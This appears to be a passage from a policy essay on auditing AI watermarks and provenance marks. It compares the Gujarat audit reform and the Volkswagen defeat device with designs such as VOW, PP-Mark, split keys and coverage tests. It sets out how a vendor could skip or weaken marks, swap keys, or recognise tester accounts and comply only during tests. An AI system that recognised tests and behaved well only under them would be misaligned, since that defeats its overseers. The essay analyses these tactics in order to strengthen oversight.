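Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without telling the regulator the results. The plants' own auditors had reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did.

Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than readings far below it. The table shows how the reform affected this clustering and false reports overall.

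| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in the same range, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The reform thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors don't explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants than at the others. These firms had been subject to safeguards against false reports all along, but they became much more honest only where the plant no longer chose and paid them and someone repeated their measurements.

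About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, mostly because of cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to believe the extreme readings, since those plants had a record of violations, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

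The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. They did so because the regulator penalised them more often. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant emitted more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only when a serious penalty was likely. The same probably applies to vendors, so better audits of marks would achieve little if regulators ignored the results or imposed trivial fines.

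The reform also did not get more plants to file reports. In each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed none. Some had closed, some disputed that the rule covered them, and others took the risk of not filing.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

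### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't answer this, because every reformed plant got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors got higher fees but no rechecks, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If there were rechecks but plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business. If auditors were assigned at random but plants still paid the old price, the fee wouldn't cover the measurements.

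The bonus for accuracy started a year later, which provides some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Nobody randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but it is consistent with the bonus making auditors more accurate. There is also tentative evidence that rechecks mattered on their own, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent recheck at one of their plants.

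A government that copied only the cheapest part, such as a few rechecks, therefore couldn't count on getting the same results.

### Who should pick and pay an auditor of AI marks?

The European Code of Practice lets vendors test their own marks and decide whether to bring in outside experts. It therefore requires less outside scrutiny than Gujarat's old system, which made an outside auditor mandatory. An expert whom the vendor chose and paid would have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. The experiment is therefore most relevant to the second control point, the strength of the mark and its exceptions, because that is what the expert would measure.

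The problem extends beyond Indian factories. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. In the United States, three former heads of the SEC, the financial regulator, supported a rule requiring public companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform left it out. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where someone other than the audited party hired the auditor.

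Applying the Gujarat reform to AI marks would be harder, partly because the engineering colleges could test a plant's water with their own instruments, while someone rechecking a text watermark needs the vendor's key or detector. An auditor who relies on the audited company for these tools is only partly independent. This makes the third and fourth control points, the key and the detector, more important than the Gujarat case suggests.

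Auditors in Gujarat could also compare their readings with legal limits. The European Code sets no minimum detection rate, so an honest auditor could report that a watermark is weak but not that it falls below a required level.

The market for auditors would be much smaller too. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited several hundred plants, so random assignment could keep auditors and plants from getting too close. There are only a few large AI vendors and probably few people able to audit their watermarks, so the same auditors would keep meeting the same vendors and might hope to work for them later. Duflo and colleagues note that a small market can give auditors more of a reputation to protect, but that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

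### Volkswagen's software recognised the test

The Gujarat reform kept one weakness of the old system. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do the same automatically for emissions tests.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation on September 18, 2015. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in some Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The law prohibits such software as a "defeat device."

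The notice covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. By then Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles, according to Yacobucci's (2015) report for the US Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*.

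Software in a car can easily detect a standard laboratory test, because the car stands on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Repeating the test would never have exposed the software, because emissions would have been low every time. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

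The EPA then made its testing less predictable. It told carmakers in writing that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

Changing who picked and paid the tester would not have caught Volkswagen, because an honest laboratory with no ties to the company would have got the same clean result from the standard test. Gujarat's auditors mostly knew, or could easily have found out, that their readings were wrong, while Volkswagen's testers were deceived. A regulator of AI marks would have to guard against both problems.

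The Volkswagen case bears on the first and second control points. A vendor knows which account each request comes from, and researchers often publish the prompts they use to test watermarks. The vendor could therefore apply a full-strength watermark to requests from a regulator's account or to well-known test prompts, and a weaker one or none to everything else. None of the outside tests of AI marks described so far found a switch like this, but they weren't designed to look for one. As with the cars, the remedy is to test under ordinary conditions, in this case by running a coverage test with new prompts from an ordinary customer's account.

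The diesel comparison fails on measurement, because the researchers could analyse exhaust without Volkswagen's help, whereas an AI vendor usually runs the detector as well. Even a public image detector runs on the vendor's servers, where software could in principle treat a suspected tester differently. For text, researchers have to identify themselves to the vendor before they can use the detector.

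Volkswagen's cheating software stayed in hundreds of thousands of cars, where investigators could examine it. An AI vendor could delete similar code from its servers in minutes. Investigators would then have to rely on the vendor's internal records or on old output that customers had saved.

A difference between official and ordinary results would also be harder to interpret than it was for diesel emissions. Hills and cold weather don't explain emissions at 40 times the limit, but a detector might find fewer watermarks in customers' texts because they had asked for more code or legal boilerplate. To rule that out, a tester would have to send the same prompts from a known account and an anonymous one.

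### Influencers and their paid posts

EU consumer law requires people who post advertisements on social media to disclose them. Unlike Volkswagen, which expected somebody to test its cars, these people can often assume that nobody will check.

The European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities finds that online influencers rarely* (2024) reported a check of 576 influencers by the Commission and the authorities of 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. It found that 97% posted commercial content but only one in five systematically disclosed it, which means about 445 advertised without consistently saying so. Some of these influencers labelled part of their advertising, and the influencers the authorities chose to check may not be typical.

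CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, reports in *Only 1 in 5 influencers consistently disclose their advertising content* that some disclosures were vague or hard to find. Some influencers wrote only "partnership" or thanked the brand instead of using a platform's own label, such as Instagram's "paid partnership". Only 34% disclosed the advertising where followers could see it without clicking "read more" or scrolling. The authorities selected 358 influencers, 62% of those they had checked, for follow-up.

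Influencers have money at stake, since influencer marketing was worth an estimated €20 billion worldwide in the year before the check, according to RTÉ. If followers were as suspicious as unravelling theory assumes, they would treat every unlabelled recommendation as an advertisement, and influencers would gain nothing by hiding the payment. Influencers may have noticed that followers are more trusting than the theory assumes, as the senders in the laboratory game did. Some may also have been unaware of the rules or thought a penalty unlikely, and the check can't distinguish between these explanations.

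The influencers' position is closest to that of a customer who posts AI content. European law makes the business or professional who uses the AI system responsible for visibly labelling a deepfake, and Instagram is making creators more responsible for labelling AI content. The check suggests that many of them won't do this reliably if a label might lose them viewers. The check is therefore relevant to the first control point, for visible labels only, and to the fifth, what happens to marks downstream. The European rule that the label must contain the letters "AI" addresses vague wording but not missing labels.

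AI marks have one large advantage over the disclosure of paid posts, because they don't have to rely on the person who posts. A payment leaves no trace in the video, so a platform can't find it by scanning the file. But an AI vendor can embed a mark before the customer receives the file, and the platform can read the mark and add a label. The low disclosure rate among influencers is therefore a poor guide to how well automatic marks would work, though it is a reason not to depend on users to disclose AI content themselves. Users may also lack the necessary information, since an influencer knows about the payment, but someone who reposts a picture may not know that it came from an AI system.

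## Designs that take control away from the vendor

Researchers have proposed several ways to make auditors less dependent on the vendor's key and detector, and each deals with some kinds of cheating better than others. A vendor that gains from missing marks has five main options:

1. Skip the mark for some customers or some kinds of content.
2. Weaken the mark until ordinary edits destroy it.
3. Leak the key or swap it. Once a key leaks, anyone can forge the mark, and the vendor can disown any output that embarrasses it. A vendor can also embed the mark with one key and run the detector with another, so that every check comes back empty.
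4. Miscalibrate the detector, for instance by demanding such a high score that most marked content fails.
5. Withhold the detector, by refusing access or limiting it so much that few people can use it.

The vendor needs only one of these to work, so a design that blocks four may change nothing if the vendor can switch to the fifth.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

With most watermarks the same key embeds and detects, so publishing it would let anyone forge the mark. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, use two keys instead. In outline, their scheme works like this:

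1. The vendor creates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking.
2. The model writes an opening passage as usual, and the server calculates a signature for it, a string of several hundred bits.
3. For each bit of the signature, the model writes a few more words and the server hashes them. If the hash gives the right bit, the server keeps the words. Otherwise the model tries again, so each bit takes two attempts on average.
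4. A reader's software hashes the same groups of words, reads off the bits and checks the signature with the public key.

A vendor that used this scheme couldn't withhold or miscalibrate the detector, because readers would run their own. The vendor could still skip the mark, but any customer or journalist with a subscription could find that out.

The signature takes up a lot of text. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the scheme on passages of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), and the detector recognised 97% of them. However, the watermark badly degraded the model's output. The small model tested solved 81% of a set of school maths problems without the watermark and 1% with it, and its score on programming problems fell from 55% to zero.

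Fairoze and colleagues proved that their scheme doesn't distort the text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* explains that the proof assumes every block of text contains a minimum amount of unpredictability, but the steps of a maths solution often contain very little. Luan and colleagues also compared the scheme with their own watermark on only one small model, and a larger model might do better.

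Editing is also a problem because this kind of detector needs an unbroken stretch of the original text, according to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026). For images, *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a construction that signs a summary of the picture and hides both in the pixels. The summary must stay the same when someone crops the picture but change when someone alters what it shows. Susser and colleagues conclude from the theory that such watermarks are unlikely to be very robust.

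Milis and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of Maryland, propose a compromise in which the server picks one of two secret keys at random for each token, and the vendor releases a detector for only one of them. By a rough calculation, the public detector needs about twice as much text as the vendor's own detector, which uses both keys. Someone who uses the public detector to remove or forge the watermark mostly disturbs the public half of the signal, and the vendor can often spot the mismatch between the two halves.

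They also measured how much a public detector helps an attacker. The table shows how often attacks on a two-key watermark succeeded when all the keys were public.

| Attack | No detector | Detector that answers yes or no | Detector that scores every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove by rephrasing | 82% | 93% | Over 99% |
| Remove by changing 10% of the words | 7% | 8% | 98% |
| Forge by changing 10% of the words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48% |

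A public detector that gives only a verdict adds little to what attackers can already do, but one that reveals scores would be reckless. The point about verdict-only detectors weakens the usual argument for keeping text detectors closed, and it is more persuasive coming from Meta, a vendor that might prefer to keep its own closed.

The split still lets the vendor decide whether a marked text counts as a forgery. If the public detector finds the watermark in an embarrassing text, the vendor can say that its private key shows the text is forged, and nobody else can check. *DHMark* (2026) uses a public registry instead of a private detector, but someone then has to run the registry honestly.

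### Detectors and keys in other hands

A regulator or a university could hold a copy of the vendor's existing key and run the detector itself. The vendor could then not refuse a check or set a misleading threshold. But each extra copy of the key makes a leak more likely, and the vendor could hand over one key and use another. The key holder would have to test fresh output regularly to rule that out.

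The topic-limited keys that Huang and colleagues propose would contain the damage from a leak and restrict what the key holder can do. A compliance team with permission to check published reports couldn't scan employees' drafts, and a stranger with a key for one subject couldn't search someone's posts to learn what else they need AI help with.

However, the vendor could still avoid detection with these keys, because its own software assigns each output a topic. It could assign embarrassing content to a topic for which it has issued no key, and that content would look like unmarked text to every outside detector.

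Luan and colleagues let the vendor keep the key but prevent it from lying about the result. Their protocol, VOW, has four steps:

1. Before using the watermark, the vendor publishes a signed record that commits it to one key, fixes the detector's rules and threshold, and states which outputs will carry the mark.
2. The auditor's software cuts the text into overlapping groups of three tokens and scrambles each group so that the vendor's server can't read it.
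3. The server applies its key to the scrambled groups and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key in the record.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof and stops if it is invalid. Otherwise it unscrambles the results, counts how many tokens the key favours and applies the published threshold.

The server can refuse to answer, but a false answer fails the check in step 4. The auditor also gets a record that a court could verify later without the vendor's help. With the threshold set to flag one unmarked text in 100,000, VOW found 99.4% of marked 200-token passages and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones.

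VOW has two significant drawbacks. Its watermark makes some words more likely than they would otherwise be, and the test model's score fell from 81% to 78% on maths and from 55% to 50% on code. The auditor also learns exactly which tokens the key favours, so a patient forger could use the service to build a text that passes. The vendor can still leave the mark out, and Luan and colleagues say checking for this typically requires sampling.

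*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secrets used in it. The vendor can prove that it ran the detector correctly while keeping its key private. Luan and colleagues point out that this design treats the text being checked as public, which is fine for a newspaper article but not for a patient's file.

These proofs show that the detector followed its rules, but the rules could still be bad. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose three verdicts: "watermark supported", "not supported" and "inconclusive". They set separate limits on how often the detector may wrongly attribute a text to AI and how often it may wrongly rule that out. If a regulator fixed both limits, a vendor couldn't hide a weak watermark behind a strict threshold, because too many results would be inconclusive.

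### Logs and fingerprints that outsiders can search

Vendors can also recognise their output from logs or stored fingerprints. If outsiders could search these records, they could identify an image even if someone had stripped its marks or it never had any. OpenAI had a search tool like this for Sora, but only its own staff could use it.

The vendor decides what goes into the log, so it can leave out the same customers whose output it leaves unmarked. Publishing a daily hash that depends on every entry would stop it from secretly deleting entries later, but wouldn't help with output it never logged. Customers could check that their own files are in the log, but those who pay for untraceable output have no reason to complain if their files are missing.

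Large logs also produce false matches. If one comparison in a trillion gives a false match, a search through ten billion images has about a 1% chance of producing one. A vendor would have to store fingerprints of its customers' private work for years, which creates a privacy risk even if nobody outside the company can see the originals.

*Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a log when a customer starts from an existing picture. The software subtly alters that picture before the AI model transforms it. To check a suspicious image, the service reconstructs the starting picture, generates the image again and compares the result with the suspicious one. But the check runs on the vendor's server, and the vendor could skip the alteration as easily as it could skip a watermark. The main tests used two older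 image models.

### Proof that the marking code ran

A vendor could prove that it embedded the mark, instead of proving that the detector ran correctly. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) attaches a receipt to each image for this purpose. It builds a pattern into the random noise that its image model starts from. The pattern depends on the prompt, the model and a secret key, among other things. PP-Mark records 1,000 points of the pattern, and the hash of the finished image selects 32 of them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that those 32 follow the embedding rule. If the vendor had falsified 125 of the 1,000 points, this check would catch it 98.7% of the time.

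Ko and Kim also tested a case that watermark research usually ignores, in which a producer signs an image's metadata but never embeds the mark. Checking only the signature accepted all 100 of these images, while PP-Mark accepted none. Checking the signature and running an ordinary detector also rejected all of them, so PP-Mark's proof wasn't needed against this form of cheating. The proof did help against a signer who tried 10,000 invented patterns for each image until one happened to fit.

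A real vendor would have the watermark's secret key, which the cheating signer lacked. PP-Mark doesn't rerun the image model to confirm that the pattern produced the image, so a vendor with the key could probably try different prompts until a valid pattern matched an unmarked image. With a 1% false-positive rate, that would take about 100 attempts. A verifier could prevent this by fixing the expected pattern in advance.

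A vendor can also avoid the proof by releasing images without receipts. Platforms could refuse such images, but a receipt covers the exact pixels, so a resized copy would need a new one. Each receipt takes about 17 seconds to create and 2.81 megabytes to store. Receipts for the ten billion images and video frames that Google has marked would take about 5,400 years to create on one machine and 28 petabytes to store. A regulator could ask for receipts for a random sample, which would take far less time and storage.

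Proving everything a large language model computed is much harder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer and found that none provided cryptographic proofs of this kind or a certificate tying each output to the model that produced it. On the paper's readiness scale, both are roughly five to ten years away.

Secure hardware is a cheaper option. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor signs a hash of the program, and outsiders compare it with the hash of the published code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains how the signature can also cover a particular input and output. The same method could show that a program containing the watermarking code produced a particular text.

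The signed report identifies the code but doesn't show that it is any good, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out. The report is still valid if the program skips the watermark for certain accounts, so someone independent has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the published hash. A careful reader would probably have found Volkswagen's test-detecting software this way.

Outsiders must also trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on the processor maker's signing system. And a vendor could run a second set of servers without the sealed area and send favoured customers there.

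### Published settings and matched outputs

Some useful evidence requires no new cryptography. Nemecek and colleagues want vendors to publish a detector that gives a score, as well as matched answers with and without the watermark. They also want vendors to disclose the watermark's strength, any cutoff below which it switches off, and how much of each type of content falls below that cutoff.

A vendor could still lie about its settings, but a specific statement is easier to disprove than a general assurance. If the vendor says 30% of its legal text is unmarked and testers find that 60% is, they have evidence that the statement is false.

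A dishonest vendor could put a stronger watermark in its matched answers than in the text it sells, so testers would have to buy some of that text and compare the two. Publishing matched images would be riskier, since attackers can use them to train removal tools. Auditors could view the images privately instead.

Some of these demands also conflict with other security measures. Milis and colleagues found that a detector that reveals detailed scores helps forgers. It would be safer to give scores to accredited testers and only a verdict to everyone else.

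Vendors have had little reason to adopt these designs voluntarily. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that the market often discourages watermarks that outsiders can audit, and calls for combining technical standards, auditors and enforcement. The European Commission could require more disclosure. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Article 50(7) of the AI Act lets the Commission set binding common rules if the Code of Practice proves inadequate.

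### Buying output as an ordinary customer

A coverage test checks whether the images customers receive carry the mark. Suppose a vendor leaves 1% of its images unmarked and the detector is almost perfect. The chance that n randomly chosen images all carry the mark is 0.99^n. At 299 images that is just under 5%, so the tester has about a 95% chance of finding at least one unmarked image. If the vendor leaves 5% unmarked, 59 images are enough for the same chance.

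One missing mark doesn't prove that the vendor left it out. Google's image detector missed 0.02% of marked images after everyday edits. At that rate, a test of 299 marked images would produce at least one miss about 6% of the time. Misses should be rarer with fresh, unedited images. Three misses would happen by chance in only about one in 30,000 such tests, so a tester who finds a single miss should buy more images before accusing the vendor.

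Text requires a larger sample because the detector misses so much. Suppose it finds 59% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, as in Nemecek and colleagues' test of 400-token passages. If a vendor leaves 10% of its text unmarked, the detector will flag

0.9 × 59% + 0.1 × 1% = 53.2%.

The tester has to distinguish 53.2% from 59%. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest vendor and wants an 80% chance of catching this one. The required number of passages is

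n = [(1.645 × √(0.59 × 0.41) + 0.84 × √(0.532 × 0.468)) ÷ 0.058]² ≈ 450.

The table shows how the sample grows as the vendor skips less. The last column uses the 95% detection rate that OpenAI reported for 400-token passages on psychology.

| Share left unmarked | Images, near-perfect detector | Text, 59% detection | Text, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 450 | 50 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,800 | 170 |
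| 1% | 299 | 44,500 | 3,500 |

A better text watermark would make it much easier to catch a vendor that skips marks, which gives that vendor another reason to keep its watermark weak.

The calculation for text assumes that the tester knows the detection rate for fully marked output. The vendor could explain away the shortfall by claiming that the true rate is 53%. Published settings and matched outputs would help establish the rate. Alternatively, the tester could send the same prompts from a known auditor account and from anonymous accounts. Detecting a 10% gap in detection rates between the two groups would take about 900 passages from each.

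Testers must look like ordinary customers, or a vendor could comply only during tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. They need new prompts, normal payment methods and irregular timing.

One disguised account isn't enough, though. Suppose the vendor exempts 10% of its customers and marks everything for the rest. A tester who buys 299 images through one account has a 10% chance of catching the vendor, because either all of the account's images are marked or the account is exempt. A tester who buys one image through each of 29 accounts has a 95% chance. The largest business customers are the hardest to imitate, because they sign contracts under their own names. Testers would need some of those customers to share their output, or a regulator with the power to demand it.

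The detector can also reveal testers to the vendor. If a tester uploads 450 passages soon after buying them, the vendor could match the passages with its logs and identify the tester's accounts. The tester can make this harder by waiting before uploading and mixing in other material, but VOW would solve more of the problem because the vendor's server never sees the text.

A separate test of 299 images for each of 20 combinations of product, plan and export route would need 5,980 images, which would cost about $300 at an assumed five cents each. Staff time and setting up convincing accounts would cost more. Indicator's audits are the closest existing example of such testing. To avoid the problem in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors, someone other than the vendor should pay for the tests.

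### Signing photographs at capture

The designs so far are meant to make vendors keep marks that their customers may dislike. But a photojournalist wants to keep a signature that shows a picture is genuine. A camera can add a signed record when it takes the photograph, before any AI vendor is involved.

*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) argues for marking authentic content, on the grounds that AI watermarks are useless unless the vast majority of vendors and users adopt them. This overstates the problem, because a mark used by a few popular tools can still catch careless users. But marking authentic content does have the advantage that photographers want to show their photos are genuine, so they have a reason to sign them. An AI vendor that skips or weakens its own watermark does not affect those signatures.

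Capture-side signing has to stop people from adding a mark to a fake. In September 2025, shortly after Nikon introduced Content Credentials on its Z6III camera, a photographer found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots, could include a picture the camera had not signed, and that the camera would then sign the result. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, including those of photographers who had used the service honestly.

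Nikon's cryptography still worked, but the camera had signed an image it shouldn't have. Camera makers also have some reason to sign too many images, because customers want every feature to work with Content Credentials. Independent testers would therefore have to check AI systems and also check cameras for signatures on images that shouldn't have them.

Signatures can also endanger photographers. If each camera has its own certificate, someone could link an anonymous photograph of a protest to pictures the photographer posted under their own name. Many cameras could share one certificate, but revoking it after a security failure would then affect all their owners.

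Another objection is unequal access. People who film abuses often use whatever phone they have, and many can't afford a new one. If newsrooms started to distrust unsigned footage, these witnesses would be at a disadvantage. Device makers and the organisations that approve certificates would also gain influence over whose evidence looks trustworthy.

Platforms can strip signed records from genuine photographs as easily as from AI images. A photographer who wants to keep the signature attached needs the platform to preserve it or has to send the original file directly.

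### Measuring how much AI content circulates

Susser and colleagues suggest that a platform could use watermarks to estimate what share of its content comes from AI, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to learn how widely a disease has spread without testing each person. The estimate wouldn't depend on classifying any single file reliably.

A weak detector is good enough for this. Suppose it finds 59% of marked posts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If it flags 12.6% of a random sample, the share of marked posts is

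(12.6% − 1%) ÷ (59% − 1%) = 20%.

A sample of 10,000 posts gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, even though the detector misses 41% of the marked posts.

Users also have less reason to remove marks that nobody will use to punish individuals. Susser and colleagues expect vendors to be less resistant to publishing totals than to labelling each item. They give the example of a preprint server that stopped accepting some types of computer science paper because of a surge in AI-written submissions. Its managers could have used watermarks to measure the surge.

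The method needs a representative sample, which usually means the platform has to cooperate. It also needs vendors to mark most of their output. Susser and colleagues think a few large vendors would be enough for a useful measure, because they produce so much of the AI content in circulation. They acknowledge that unmarked content from other sources would create blind spots.

Selective marking by a large vendor is a more serious problem. Susser and colleagues note that wastewater tests need calibration against an independent source, while watermark detection is largely calibrated by design because the same system adds and detects the mark. That calibration holds only for content the vendor marks. If all the AI content on a platform came from a vendor that marked 60% of its output, the 20% estimate would mean a true share of 33%.

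Changes over time would still be meaningful if the vendor always marked the same proportion of its AI content. But if it reduced that proportion from 60% to 40%, AI content would appear to fall by a third even if the actual amount stayed the same. Comparisons between types of content can also mislead. Suppose AI wrote 30% of both the essays and the business reports on a site, and the vendor marked 90% of the AI-written essays but only 30% of the AI-written reports. The platform would estimate that AI wrote 27% of the essays and 9% of the reports.

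Coverage tests can correct for much of this. If 450 purchased passages showed that the vendor marks 60% of its output, give or take 8 percentage points, the true share in the first example would be between about 30% and 38%. The correction works only if the purchased passages resemble what people post and testers repeat the purchases often enough to notice changes. The wastewater approach can therefore work with a weak watermark and a known gap in coverage, but a vendor can still distort its estimates by secretly varying what it marks.

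### Designs against insider actions

In the table, "prevents" means a vendor that follows the design can't take the action, and "exposes" means outsiders can find out if the vendor takes it.

| Design | Skip the mark | Weaken the mark | Leak or swap the key | Miscalibrate the detector | Withhold the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly verifiable watermark | Exposes, if people test fresh output | Exposes | Exposes a swap, not a leak | Prevents | Prevents |
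| Split key, half public | Exposes, if people test fresh output | Exposes | Exposes a swap of the public key | Prevents for the public half only | Prevents for the public half only, once released |
| Outside body holds key and detector | Exposes, if it tests fresh output | Exposes | Exposes a swap; makes a leak likelier | Prevents | Prevents |
| VOW | No | No | Prevents a swap in the detector only | Prevents | No |
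| Searchable logs and fingerprints | Identifies unmarked output if the vendor logged it | Same | Works without the key | No | No |
| PP-Mark receipts | Only for images with receipts | Partly, for images with receipts | Exposes a swap, not a leak | Prevents, as anyone can check | Prevents for images with receipts |
| Secure hardware | Only on the sealed servers, if someone audits the code | Same | Prevents a swap on those servers | Only if the detector runs there too | No |
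| Published settings and matched outputs | Makes hidden exceptions easier to prove | Exposes, if the outputs are genuine | No | Exposes | No |
| Coverage tests | Exposes | Exposes, if testers also edit the output | Exposes a swap as missing marks | Exposes, but can't always tell it from skipping | No; needs a detector |
| Signing photographs at capture | Doesn't depend on the AI vendor | Same | Camera keys can leak too | Doesn't depend on the AI vendor | Same |
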